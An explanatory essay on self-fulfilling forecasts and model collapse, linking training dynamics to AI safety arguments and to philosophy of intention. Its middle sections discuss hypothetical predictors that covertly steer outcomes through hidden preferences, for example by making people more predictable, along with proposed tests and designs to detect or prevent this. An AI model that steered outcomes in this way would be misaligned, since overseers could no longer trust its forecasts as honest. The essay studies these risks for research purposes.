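Unlike in this example, a word that is missing from one batch keeps some probability in a language model, because developers train the model in small steps. The same internal numbers also affect many different answers, so noise from one question can affect the answers to others. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sampled answers from the language model Qwen3-32B with unadjusted probabilities and trained the model on them (*On-Policy Distillation*, 2025). At every practical learning rate, the model got worse at following instructions. The researchers suggest that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution,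 and that the resulting updates gradually move the model away from where it started, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

They had more success in another experiment, where the teacher stayed fixed. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, scored 85% on an instruction-following test, but only 79% after training on a mixture of company documents and its own chat answers. They then had the model generate new answers and trained it to match the probabilities that its original version, the teacher, gave each token. Its score rose to 83%. The original version doesn't change as the new one learns, so it gives training a definite target, as the weather does in ordinary forecasting.

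### Mixing in outside data

Outside data also pulls p towards a fixed value. Suppose each round adds one word from human writers, who use "red" 30% of the time, to the 100 words from the model. The new p is (100p + 0.3)/101 on average, which is slightly closer to 0.3. This is nearly the same as the earlier case in which 99% of runs complied with the forecast and 1% ignored it.

Jangjoo and colleagues prove that even one outside data point a round can prevent complete collapse, however many samples the model contributes. But in the example with 100 samples, p still spends long periods close to zero, since it averages 0.3 in the long run with a standard deviation of about 0.27. If human writers supply 100 words a round instead of one, the standard deviation falls to about 0.04.

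Results on larger systems disagree about how much outside data is enough:

- *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models that generate data by gradually removing noise. When fresh data made up 10% of each round, errors accumulated and the outputs spread out further and further. At 90% they stayed stable.
- *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that a mixture is safe only while the synthetic share stays below a limit that depends on the task.
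- *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even in mixtures, and suggests that fresh real data may be necessary in every round.
- Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that collapse can be avoided if developers keep all the old data and add synthetic data to it, according to *Technohybridism* (2026).

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the word "collapse", which can mean losing all variety or just becoming less accurate. Including one human-written word in each round of training keeps the model from losing all variety, but does little to stop it from becoming less accurate.

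The red-and-blue example shows why the last result holds even though the real data becomes a vanishing share of the total. Suppose developers start with 100 human words, add 100 from the model each round, and refit p to everything collected so far. By the tenth round, the new words are only one part in eleven of the data and can barely move p. Even over infinitely many rounds, the expected variance falls by only about 0.6% in total. The model stays near its first estimate, but it doesn't get any closer to the truth about human writers.

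### Attracting and repelling fixed points

In unconstrained self-prediction, correction doesn't push the forecast in any direction. With most other response functions, repeated correction moves forecasts towards some fixed points and away from others. A fixed point is attracting if forecasts that start close to it move closer, and repelling if they move away. When each new forecast is the frequency that the last one produced, a fixed point is attracting if the slope of the response function f there is between −1 and 1, and repelling if the slope is steeper.

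In the bank example, the correct forecasts of a run were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The slopes of f at these points are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64, so 0.1 and 0.9 are attracting and 0.6 is repelling. A newspaper that starts by printing 0.59 and keeps correcting itself will end up at 0.1, and the bank will probably survive. If it starts at 0.61, it will end up at 0.9, and the bank will probably fail.

Smaller corrections can make more fixed points attracting. When the public did the opposite of what it read, so that f(p) = 1 − p, full corrections made the forecast alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. If the forecaster moves only a tenth of the way each time, the forecasts go from 0.8 to 0.74 to 0.69 and approach 0.5. With small enough steps, a fixed point is attracting whenever the slope of f there is less than 1.

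Temperature, a setting that developers use to make text more or less varied, can also create a pull where there was none, and so determine which fixed point a model reaches. At a temperature of 0.5, a program squares the odds of "red" before drawing the word. If developers repeatedly train the model on words drawn this way, a starting probability of 0.7 rises to 0.84, then 0.97, then 0.999, even without sampling noise. Certainty about either word is attracting and 0.5 is repelling, so the model moves towards certainty about whichever word was more likely at the start. At temperatures above 1, the pulls reverse and the model moves towards 0.5. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves more generally that a low temperature makes the model concentrate on a few outputs.

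### Stop-gradients

When a forecast affects the outcome, the slope of its expected score has one term that rewards accuracy and another that rewards making the outcome more predictable. On average, training on observed outcomes includes only the accuracy term, because it treats each outcome as fixed. Programmers call this a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when computing a slope even though it would change.

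In the concert example, the two terms cancelled at a forecast of 0.835. With a stop-gradient, only the accuracy term remains, and the forecast falls to the correct value of 0.5. In unconstrained self-prediction, the accuracy term is zero everywhere, so the average adjustment was zero.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe the situation as a game between two players. One chooses a forecast to match the current beliefs about the outcome, and the other updates those beliefs to f(p). The game is in equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing its choice alone, only if the forecast is a fixed point. The players could be two parts of a single AI system. A model might learn to work this way from historical data, which its forecasts can't influence.

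Treutlein and Hudson consider such a predictor safer than one that maximizes its score, because its forecasts are honest and no goal determines which fixed point it reaches. That depends on its starting state and the details of its search. This is reassuring only if most of the fixed points it might reach are harmless. The corrections made by the newspaper that started at 0.61 led to a bank run, though it wasn't trying to cause one.

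Some training methods restore the missing term, which is the effect of a forecast on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning, which tries out different forecasts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores already include this effect, so the method moves towards the best-scoring forecast, whether or not it is correct. A search over training methods can do the same. If developers train twenty copies of a model in different ways and keep the one that best predicts its own text, they will tend to keep the most repetitive copy, even if training gave no copy an incentive to be repetitive.

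Forecasters also gain less from influencing the outcome when many of them share that influence. In the earlier example, a trader with many shares in a concert's success kept buying because each purchase made a sell-out more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a market that publishes a weighted average of its traders' forecasts. If each trader has little weight, traders can profit little from influencing the outcome, and the market's forecast is close to a fixed point.

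### The "Predictors as Agents" argument

The 2019 blog post *Predictors as Agents* argued that training would favor the best-scoring fixed point. In its example, a powerful model predicts what a camera in an AI lab will record. People in the lab read the predictions, so the predictions must account for their reactions. Bob, who suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him, checks what the model predicts she will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumors about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him.

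Both predictions come true. According to the post, the model would choose whichever story was easier to predict, so a system trained only to predict could end up behaving like an agent. In an extreme case, it might find a speech that made its listeners act in a very predictable and terrible way.

The author later withdrew the argument. Suppose the model predicts story A 70% of the time and story B 30% of the time, and each prediction comes true. The camera then records A 70% of the time, matching the model's predictions. Training will improve the details of both stories, but it won't shift probability from A to B, even if B is much easier to predict. The shares can drift, as in the resampling example, but A is more likely to take over because it starts with the larger share. The author also came to expect that models would tend toward simpler fixed points because they are easier to learn.

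The author had at first defended the argument in the comments, reasoning that training adjusts a whole neural network, which might contain a routine for finding fixed points, so training would favor routines that found high-scoring fixed points. This could happen if developers compared whole networks by how well each predicted the events it had caused, as in the search over twenty copies, but ordinary training doesn't make that comparison.

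A reader answered with a counterexample based on reflective oracles. A program M queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability above 0.3. If the oracle returns "yes", M outputs 1 with probability 0.9. If it returns "no", M outputs 0. Both answers are consistent, but "no" scores 0 because it makes M perfectly predictable, while "yes" scores −0.33 because it leaves some uncertainty.

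The reader proposed to find an oracle by small adjustments, starting with one that answers yes half the time. M then outputs 1 in about 45% of runs. This is above 30%, so the correct answer is yes, and the procedure moves the oracle 1% of the way towards always answering yes. The probability of yes rises to 0.505, which puts M's output further above 30%. From this start, or any other above one third, many repetitions produce an oracle that almost always answers yes, which is the worse-scoring solution.

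The reader added that a neural network would reach the same result, since a single number describes the oracle in this example. The author replied that reflective oracles were an unusual case, but now expected models to tend toward fixed points that are easy to compute rather than those that leave the least uncertainty.

### Models that take their own actions as evidence

A model trained to predict people's actions can also choose actions, if a program carries out whatever the model predicts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) explains why this can go wrong even when the predictions are perfect. One problem is the auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence of something it never observed. Ortega and colleagues analyzed this delusion in 2021.

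One example is an expert trader who always knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall, buys or sells accordingly, and so always makes a profit. A model trained on records of these trades, without the expert's information, learns that both buying and selling lead to profit. When the model trades, it can only guess, and it is right half the time. But it still predicts a profit after every trade, because in the records a purchase was a sign that the stock would rise and a sale was a sign that it would fall.

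Language models may do something similar with text. A model that can't identify the author of a research paper might guess "Maxwell". The input to its next run then names Maxwell as the author. People who write such a statement usually know who wrote the paper, so the model may go on to treat its guess as a fact.

To test whether further training helps, Douglas and colleagues invented a game with a 15-switch padlock. Ten of the code's settings are the same in every game and five are random. They trained a small model on games played by experts who knew the whole code and entered it correctly the first time. The model learned to predict that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches, although it could only guess their settings.

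Douglas and colleagues then trained it further on its own games, labeled with whether the lock had opened. The divergence between its predictions and the true chance of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its rate of finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the training mainly made its predictions about its own guesses more realistic. A model that learned only from random play found the code in 0.05% of games. Training could correct the model's predictions against whether the lock opened, an outside fact that the choice between "red" and "blue" did not provide.

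### Training on successes

Douglas and colleagues use a card game to illustrate a second problem. In each of three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best strategy. A heart in the first round gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever the player does later. Any other sequence loses.

Suppose a model is trained on games by players who choose at random. A quarter of those who start with a diamond win, because they must then choose two more diamonds. Half of those who start with a heart win, so a winner is twice as likely to have started with a heart as with a diamond. If a program prompts the model for a winning player's first move, the model will output "diamond" only a third of the time. After starting with a diamond, though, it would choose diamonds in both remaining rounds, because every winner who started that way did. Its first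 move therefore reflects how often random players go on to win, even though the model would play the remaining rounds much better than they did.

Suppose the model then plays many games and is trained only on the ones it wins. It now always wins when it starts with a diamond, but only half the time when it starts with a heart. Each further round of training therefore doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond.

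| Player | Odds of diamond to heart on first move | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1:1 | 0.38 |
| Model trained on their wins | 1:2 | 0.67 |
| After one round on its own wins | 1:1 | 0.75 |
| After two rounds | 2:1 | 0.83 |
| After three rounds | 4:1 | 0.90 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly training a model on only the games it wins brings it toward a best possible strategy. The proof covers any win-or-lose game with finitely many situations, actions and rounds. It ignores sampling error and assumes that the model initially gives every action some chance. Training on all the games would, on average, leave the model's odds of choosing each action unchanged. Discarding the losses makes the same training optimize for winning, although the model is still only learning to predict which moves appear in its data.

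Another experiment applied repeated training to tic-tac-toe. A model was trained on all 255,168 possible games, asked to play as a winner would, and then trained on 10,000 of the resulting games against a random opponent. Counting a draw as half a win, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82, and a second round raised it to 0.83. When it moved second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68. However, the gap between how the model played when asked to win and how it played otherwise did not shrink consistently. The theorem guarantees only that this gap vanishes in the limit.

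For a game with one decision, the proof shows that an action's probability after k rounds is exactly proportional to its starting probability times rᵏ, where r is its chance of success. If two actions are equally successful, the odds between them never change. This applies to a machine that developers reward only for correctly naming the word it is printing. Every answer succeeds, so filtering out failures removes nothing, and "red" and "blue" keep their original odds apart from drift.

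Any other reason for discarding answers would break the tie. If reviewers throw away 10% of the "blue" answers because they dislike the word, the odds of "red" grow by a factor of 1/0.9 each round. Starting from even, the odds exceed 100 to 1 after 44 rounds.

Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, use this effect deliberately to make language models forget private information. For each sensitive question, a program samples several answers from the model, tends to pick those that differ most from the model's original answer, and trains the model on them. They prove that, without sampling errors, repeating this process drives the model toward the answers the program is most likely to pick, provided the model had some chance of giving those answers at the start.

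Even a weak preference among a model's outputs can drive it to near certainty when it trains on the ones selected. Suppose a program draws two words from the model, each either "red" or "blue", and keeps one for training, picking "red" 60% of the time when they differ. Each round changes the probability of "red" from p to p² + 1.2p(1 − p). Certainty about "red" (p = 1) is an attracting fixed point, and certainty about "blue" (p = 0) is a repelling one. A model that starts at p = 0.5 passes 0.99 after 22 rounds.

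A model can also supply the preference itself. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, a 2026 conference paper, studies models that learn from a copy of themselves that has been shown one of the model's own correct answers. The trained model is more likely to answer correctly on the first try, but its answers are less varied, so further tries help less. The paper attributes the loss of variety to the copy, which evaluates each new attempt in light of the correct answer it was shown and so passes on the model's existing biases.

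## Whether the free choice falls to hidden preferences

A machine that can print "red" or "blue" with equal accuracy still has to print one of them. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, worries that a capable system could use this freedom to bring about outcomes it prefers. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an AI system how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if the system gave them. The system's choice will help decide the company's future, but the founder's question gives it no basis for choosing.

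The worry rests on four premises:

1. Accuracy does not determine the answer.
2. Something in the system therefore does.
3. That something favors some consequences over others, across many questions.
4. A tendency of that kind is a preference.

If all four are true, the predictor has a hidden preference, meaning a stable tendency, not specified by the training objective, to pick among equally accurate answers according to their consequences.

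Premise 1 is true in unconstrained self-prediction and in the cases of the start-up and the bank, where a few forecasts are correct. It is false for most other questions, including those where a weak outside influence leaves a single correct forecast. The rest of the argument therefore applies only to questions with several consistent answers.

### Why a predictor might choose by consequences

Hubinger and colleagues give the strongest reasons to believe premise 3. Suppose a company trains a model on old stock prices and news, asks it for a stock's price a year from now, and trades on the answer. If the model takes that trading into account, it can work out that predicting a fall would cause a sell-off, which would make the price fall. A predicted rise might come true in the same way. A model that solves for a self-consistent forecast is choosing its output by how that output changes the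 world, and may lead to an outcome nobody asked for.

Hubinger and colleagues don't assume that models generally try to maximize accuracy, but they point out that even this seemingly harmless goal could be dangerous, because dead people are easier to predict than live ones. A model that maximized some unknown quantity would seem even more dangerous. Developers can't solve the problem by telling the model which outcomes are desirable, because then "you're effectively just building an agent."

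This is a serious problem for a model that already calculates the effects of its forecasts and compares them. But a system can reach a fixed point without comparing them, as the newspaper did by repeatedly correcting its forecast of a bank run.

### What else could settle the answer

Premise 2 is true in nearly every case, since a machine's output has a cause. But different answers can have different causes, and premise 3 requires a single cause that works in the same direction across many questions.

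Several ordinary causes can settle the choice regardless of its consequences. Developers usually set a model's internal numbers at random before training, so two copies trained on the same text can end up with different answers to a question that the text doesn't determine. If "red" is more common than "blue" in the text, the model may print "red" for that reason alone. The proof-searching program printed whichever color it looked for first. A program may also draw a word at random.

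Suppose a tester writes 100 questions and for each one tosses a coin to decide whether "red" or "blue" will send $10 to a charity. A machine that always prints "red" will send money about 50 times. The chance that it will do so 80 times or more is below one in a billion.

Outside such a test, though, a given word often has the same consequence each time. A machine that tends to print "yes" might approve one loan after another, just as a machine that favored lending would. The first machine's answers consistently favor borrowers, but it would print "yes" just as often if "yes" meant refusing the loan. Premise 3 is true of this machine only if "favors" means "has one-sided effects", but the conclusion requires the machine's answers to depend on those effects.

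Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that such dependence is unlikely to arise by accident. They propose a predictor that is trained on a fixed set of data and never rewarded for what its forecasts bring about. To cause a harm that is hard to bring about, the predictor would have to give many coordinated wrong answers. They prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar accuracy, and C is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

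The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the conclusion depends on whether C and R are small, which Bengio and colleagues support with plausibility arguments instead of measurements. Part of their case is weaker when several answers are correct, because a predictor can then steer by choosing among them without making any errors for training to remove. The rarity argument still applies, since haphazard choices seldom combine to carry out a plan.

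However, training can supply the missing coordination. If reviewers reward answers whose consequences they like, a model may learn to favor those consequences. Developers often adjust language models with human ratings after pretraining, and Hubinger and colleagues say they don't know when the adjusted model still behaves as a predictor. Even training on fixed text may have this effect, because the text describes many people who choose actions for their consequences, and a model that predicts them may choose as they do. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that Premise 3 is true of some systems, but the premise doesn't follow from the fact that accuracy alone doesn't determine the answer.

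### Telling a preference from a bias or a habit

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people choose when they take one option because they prefer it. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins is picking.

Premise 4 also requires distinguishing preferences from biases and habits. A machine with a bias toward "red" prints it more often regardless of the consequences. A machine with a habit prints "red" because that word once brought rewards, and continues after the rewards stop. A machine with a preference switches words when the other word starts to bring the consequence it favors.

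Psychologists separate habits from goal-directed actions by changing an action's consequences. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers gave mice 45 minutes' access to the drink that a lever had delivered in training. Mice with limited training then pressed the lever less than they did after filling up on another flavor, so their pressing depended on how much they wanted the drink. In *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior*, researchers swapped the foods that two levers delivered, retrained rats for five days, and tested whether they would use the new arrangement.

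Heavy practice doesn't necessarily produce a habit. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, paid people in coins for pressing keys. At first, pressing earned coins 60% of the time and waiting earned none. Later, waiting earned coins 90% of the time, so it was better to stop pressing. In the first experiment, the rate of pressing fell from 0.90 to 0.38 a second for a heavily practiced response, and from 0.88 to 0.36 for a response practiced a quarter as much. Two further experiments also found no sign that extra practice made people less flexible.

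*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects and it had a way to learn this. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right will start going left if the cheese moves there. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it won't change if the pipe gets wider.

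A swap test applies this idea to a machine that names the word it is printing:

1. Tell the machine that "red" will send $10 to a flood-relief charity and "blue" will send it to a chess club.
2. In an equal number of fresh sessions, exchange the two recipients and leave everything else alone.
3. Compare how often it prints each word.

Either word is correct in every session. The machine's choice follows the word if it prints "red" 80% of the time under both arrangements, and the charity if that rate falls from 80% under the first to 20% under the second. A fall from 90% to 70% indicates that both the word and the charity affect the choice, since the machine then prints "red" in 80% of all sessions and helps the charity in 60%.

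This test alone can't distinguish a habit from a bias, because neither responds to the swap. Kenton and colleagues' thermostat example suggests how to tell them apart. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the installed thermostat won't adapt, but designers who had known about the change would have built a different one. A tester can likewise train two copies of a machine, reversing the consequences for one.

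| What settles the answer | Does it follow a swap made before training? | Does it follow a swap made after training? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | no | no |
| Habit | yes | no |
| Preference | yes | yes |

If the machine doesn't register the new arrangement, a preference will look like a bias. Molinero and colleagues found that even human participants differed widely in how they judged the changed payoffs. One pair of words is not enough to show a stable tendency, so a tester would need many questions with different words and consequences. A language model might favor the charity only because the people in its training text would, but that still counts as a hidden preference here because the definition concerns what the model does, not why.

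The same method can detect a preference for predictable outcomes. If a faulty screen garbles "blue" more often than "red", the tester can change the fault so that it garbles "red" more often. A predictor that chooses whatever is easiest to forecast will then switch to "blue".

Bengio and colleagues describe a mathematical condition related to the swap test. They consider ways of relabeling future events that leave the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives every relabeled question the same probability as the original.

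In one example, a marker moves along a number line, one step at a time. The predictor forecasts the probability that the next step will be to the right, and this becomes the true probability as long as it lies between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct. Suppose the predictor forecasts 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of 10, and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. These correct forecasts steer the marker toward 10. If it starts at 0, it reaches 10 after about 20 steps on average, and then spends about 78% of its time within one step of 10.

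Exchanging left and right around 0 exposes the predictor that steers toward 10. A consequence-invariant predictor that gives a step to the right probability 3/4 at position 5 must give a step to the left probability 3/4 at position −5, but this predictor favors a step to the right at both positions. A predictor that steers toward 0 passes this test, because the exchange leaves 0 where it was. Bengio and colleagues also say that consequence invariance is hard to check from a system's answers alone, so they treat it mainly as a requirement for training.

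### FixDT, which chooses openly

In *FixDT*, Demski (2023) describes an agent that openly chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts. FixDT is short for "fixed-point decision theory", a name Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant, who also contributed most to the ideas.

The agent starts with a response function, its view of how the world would react to each forecast it might choose. It then chooses a forecast under two constraints. Under the epistemic constraint, the forecast must be a fixed point. Under the instrumental constraint, the agent must choose the fixed point with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good it considers an outcome. Demski requires the response function to be continuous so that at least one fixed point exists.

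In the bank example, the fixed points were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If a run has utility 0 and no run has utility 1, the expected utilities at these points are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, so the agent forecasts 0.1. A forecast of 0 would make a run slightly less likely, but it would be inaccurate, so the epistemic constraint rules it out. In unconstrained self-prediction, the constraint rules out no forecasts, so the agent chooses by utility alone.

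Such an agent needs no separate list of actions. A robot's motor could run with whatever probability the robot assigns to the motor running. Certainty that the motor will run and certainty that it won't are both fixed points, so a robot that wants to move becomes certain that the motor will run. Demski suggests that typing could work the same way, with fingers that respond to what the typist expects them to type.

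Learning which parts of the world respond this way is difficult. The robot sees whether the motor runs, but not how the motor would have responded to other forecasts. Demski considers a false theory that pulls every forecast halfway toward a bad fixed point. This pull matters most when the motor copies the forecast.

Suppose the robot gives 99% of its trust to the correct theory, f(p) = p, and 1% to a false one, f(p) = p/2. Its combined response function is

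0.99p + 0.01 × p/2 = 0.995p,

whose only fixed point is 0. The robot becomes certain that the motor will stay off, and the motor stays off. Both theories predicted this, so the robot has no reason to trust the false one any less, and it never discovers that it could have moved.

A motor that runs exactly when the forecast is above 0.5 is easier to learn about. With the same division of trust, a forecast of about 0.995 is a fixed point, and if the robot settles on it, the motor runs. The probability of this was 1 under the correct theory and about 0.5 under the false one, so each run roughly halves the odds of the false theory.

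More generally, Demski expects agents to be able to learn about attracting fixed points but not repelling ones, even though an attracting fixed point may be terrible and a repelling one wonderful. In Demski's example, a news network forecasts bank runs honestly, but there are always about 5% more runs than it forecasts. To stay honest, the network keeps raising its forecasts, which causes more runs. The executives could order reporters to cut every figure by 10%, but the figures would then be dishonest, and viewers could learn to add the 10% back.

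Engineers could instead build motors that shift the robot's probabilities toward success before acting on them. Demski objects that such motors would need a criterion for success, and might as well make the decision themselves.

Kosoy's comment on the post sketches how learning could work over time. An agent watches two devices, each with two positions. It controls one, and the other is a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which. The controlled device exaggerates the agent's forecast. With the response function Kosoy suggests, the agent can start by giving one position of each device a probability of 0.68. The controlled device then takes that position about 85% of the time and the coin 50%, so the agent soon learns which one it controls. If the controlled device copied the forecast exactly, the only consistent starting forecast would be 0.5, so both devices would behave like fair coins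 and the agent would never learn which one it controls.

This counts against premise 3 for a predictor that can learn about its influence only from observed outcomes, because unconstrained self-prediction is the copying case. It is a weaker objection for a language model, because its training text includes explanations of how programs draw words from a model's probabilities, so the model might represent its influence without having learned it by trial.

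### Choosing at random, by rule or not at all

In Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor makes forecasts and a separate program chooses among the consistent ones. That program has to follow explicit criteria that people can audit, such as choosing the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm. The whole system then has a preference, as Hubinger and colleagues' remark about building an agent implies, but the preference isn't hidden.

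A coin toss keeps even an open preference from affecting the choice. Stone's *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking from a formal lottery such as a coin toss. A machine told to pick arbitrarily may follow a bias, but a lottery run by other people has known odds. If a fair coin decides between "red" and "blue", the machine will print each word half the time, however the tester arranges the consequences.

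The choice of forecast affects the outcome even when no one wants a run. If a lottery gives the three correct bank forecasts equal chances, the average probability of a run is (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3, or about 53%. Always publishing 0.1, the best correct forecast, would make it 10%. Across 100 such banks, the lottery would cause about 43 more runs.

A lottery removes the predictor's preference only if the predictor has no control over which options go into it. If the predictor leaves out 0.1, the lottery can only produce 0.6 or 0.9. Adding "crimson" to "red" and "blue" raises the chance of a reddish word from one half to two thirds.

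Heitzig proposes instead that the system report a set of probabilities according to a rule fixed in advance. Readers may narrow the set down and act on any part of it. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result, including the one that would hold if the system gave no answer, and the system reports the smallest such set. In a worked version of the start-up example, where the chance of success without a forecast is 0.4, the smallest set includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because reactions that start from 0.4 lead down toward 0.1. A second version of the rule must also include every self-fulfilling forecast, which gives the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions a real modeling decision, so some discretion passes from the system to its designers.

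When f(p) = p, the second version gives every probability from 0 to 1, which is true but uninformative. The first version gives only the probability that would hold without a forecast, provided that announcing a range never produces a probability outside that range. A machine that draws its next word from its own forecast has no probability of that kind until a programmer supplies a default.

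## How philosophers separate predicting an act from deciding on it

People also forecast their own acts, and their confidence can help the forecasts come true. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a case she called Leap, in which a man named Bob is about to leap across a chasm. His chance of making it always equals his confidence that he will, so if he is 30% confident, his chance is 30%. Leap is an example of unconstrained self-prediction by a person instead of a machine.

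Greaves asked what credence, or degree of confidence, Bob should have if he only wants his beliefs to be reasonable. As with the machine, every answer would be accurate, and certainty of either outcome would score best. Philosophers disagree about which credences Bob's evidence permits, and about whether a belief that brings about an act is still a prediction or has become a decision.

### What Bob's evidence permits

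On one view, Bob may have any credence he likes, because once he has it, he can cite it as evidence that his chance matches it. Antill (2018), in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, rejects this kind of view but lists seven writers who accept at least part of it. Many philosophers allow that two reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they weigh it differently. This view goes much further, because it implies that one person, weighing the same evidence in the same way, could reasonably be sure that he will live or sure that he will die.

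Another view permits only the credences with the best expected accuracy, 0 and 1. A second case from Greaves counts against this view. Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − c/2, where c is her credence that the first child is there. Suppose her penalty is the squared error of each credence. If she is certain that the first child is there (c = 1), each of the ten comes out with probability 1/2, and a credence of 1/2 gives a penalty of 0.25 per child, or 2.5 in all. If she is certain that the lawn is empty (c = 0), her penalty is 1 for that mistake and 0 for the other ten, since they are then sure to come out and she can have credence 1 that they will.

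Emily gets a higher total accuracy score if she denies that the child in plain view is there, but nobody would call that denial reasonable. Greaves concluded that the ordinary idea of a reasonable belief doesn't fit the aim of maximizing accuracy. So the high accuracy scores for degrees of belief of 0 and 1 don't show that Bob's evidence supports either one.

A third view is that his evidence supports no credence. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, argues that someone who will be right whatever she believes has no reason to believe rather than disbelieve. Bob knows that his chance of making the jump will equal his credence, but he can't work out either number until he has settled the other. But he must jump in some state of mind. If he settles on 0.5 for no particular reason, he will again be right about his chance, and he will have a 50% chance of dying.

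Bob wants to live, so he has an obvious practical reason to be certain of success. The question of whether that desire can also be a reason to believe that he will live comes up again with ordinary decisions.

### Velleman's self-fulfilling expectations

In "Epistemic Freedom" and *Practical Reflection*, both from 1989, David Velleman argued that an intention is a belief that makes itself true. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, illustrates Velleman's account with Tamsin, who is wondering whether to go to bed or stay up reading and has some desire to do each. According to Velleman, she also has a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what she is doing as she begins to do it. This desire gives her an extra motive to do whatever she expects to do.

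As an invented example, suppose Tamsin's desire to go to bed has strength 5, her desire to read has strength 4, and expecting to do either one adds 3 to her desire to do it. If she expects to go to bed, that desire is stronger by 8 to 4, and she goes to bed. If she expects to read, the desire to read is stronger by 7 to 5, and she reads. Both expectations are fixed points, so whichever one she adopts will be correct.

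If her desire to go to bed had strength 8, her motivation to read would total only 7 even if she expected to read, so only an expectation of going to bed would be correct. Velleman accepts the odd result that people can't decide to do what they already overwhelmingly want to do.

Some self-fulfilling beliefs are not intentions. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, gives the example of an insomniac who believes he won't sleep, stays awake because of that belief, and knows that the belief is keeping him awake. Nobody would say he intends to stay awake. Velleman therefore adds that, for a belief to be an intention, a desire for the outcome must have produced it, and it must represent itself as self-fulfilling and as the product of that desire.

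Velleman uses this account to explain why people feel free. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, quotes Velleman's distinction between two ways the future can be open. It is metaphysically open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature don't determine what will happen. It is epistemically open if they don't determine how someone must describe the future to describe it correctly. Tamsin's evening could be epistemically open even if it was already determined that she would go to bed. Velleman thinks people mistake their freedom to say different things about what they will do for a real possibility of doing different things.

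People have this freedom even when they know what they will do. In an example that Velleman adapts from Elizabeth Anscombe, a doctor tells a patient where the nurse will take him, and the nurse takes him there because the doctor said so. Even if the doctor had complete evidence that he would say "the operating theater", he would still have been right if he had said "the ward" instead.

### Anscombe and knowledge without observation

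Anscombe had drawn the line between prediction and intention differently in *Intention* (1957). "I am going to be sick" is normally a prediction, which the speaker bases on evidence such as nausea. "I am going to take a walk" normally expresses an intention, which the speaker doesn't infer from evidence that a walk is likely. Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. A woman writing a letter doesn't have to watch her hand to know she is writing one.

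Her best-known example is a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man has butter on his list but comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective wrote down butter, the mistake is in the record, and buying butter the next day won't correct it. A prediction is like the detective's record in that it is wrong if it doesn't match the act, whereas failing to do what one intended is a mistake in the act.

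Velleman can explain how someone could know about their own act without observing it, because their belief helps to cause the act and they know that it does. But Velleman treats the intention as a belief, so when the shopper buys margarine, he has made a false prediction as well as a wrong purchase. Under Anscombe's test, the purchase is his only mistake.

Bob's credence does badly on her test. If he was certain he would land safely and then fell, someone could fairly say he jumped badly. But if his credence in landing safely was 0.7 and he fell, there may be nothing wrong with either the credence or the jump. Unlike a credence, an intention to clear the chasm has no numerical value to compare with what happens.

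### Langton's objection

Rae Langton objects that Velleman makes every intention a leap of faith. Her *Intention as Faith* (2004) begins with William James's mountaineer, who can escape from a ledge only by a jump he has never tried. He will make it if he is confident and fall if he hesitates. Langton points out that his confidence goes beyond his evidence and that he has it because he wants to get across. These are usually marks of a bad belief, even when the belief turns out to be true.

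Holton uses a simpler case to separate two worries. A box contains a square of card that is whatever color you believe it to be. One worry is whether you could form any belief about its color, knowing only this. The other is whether you ought to, even if you could.

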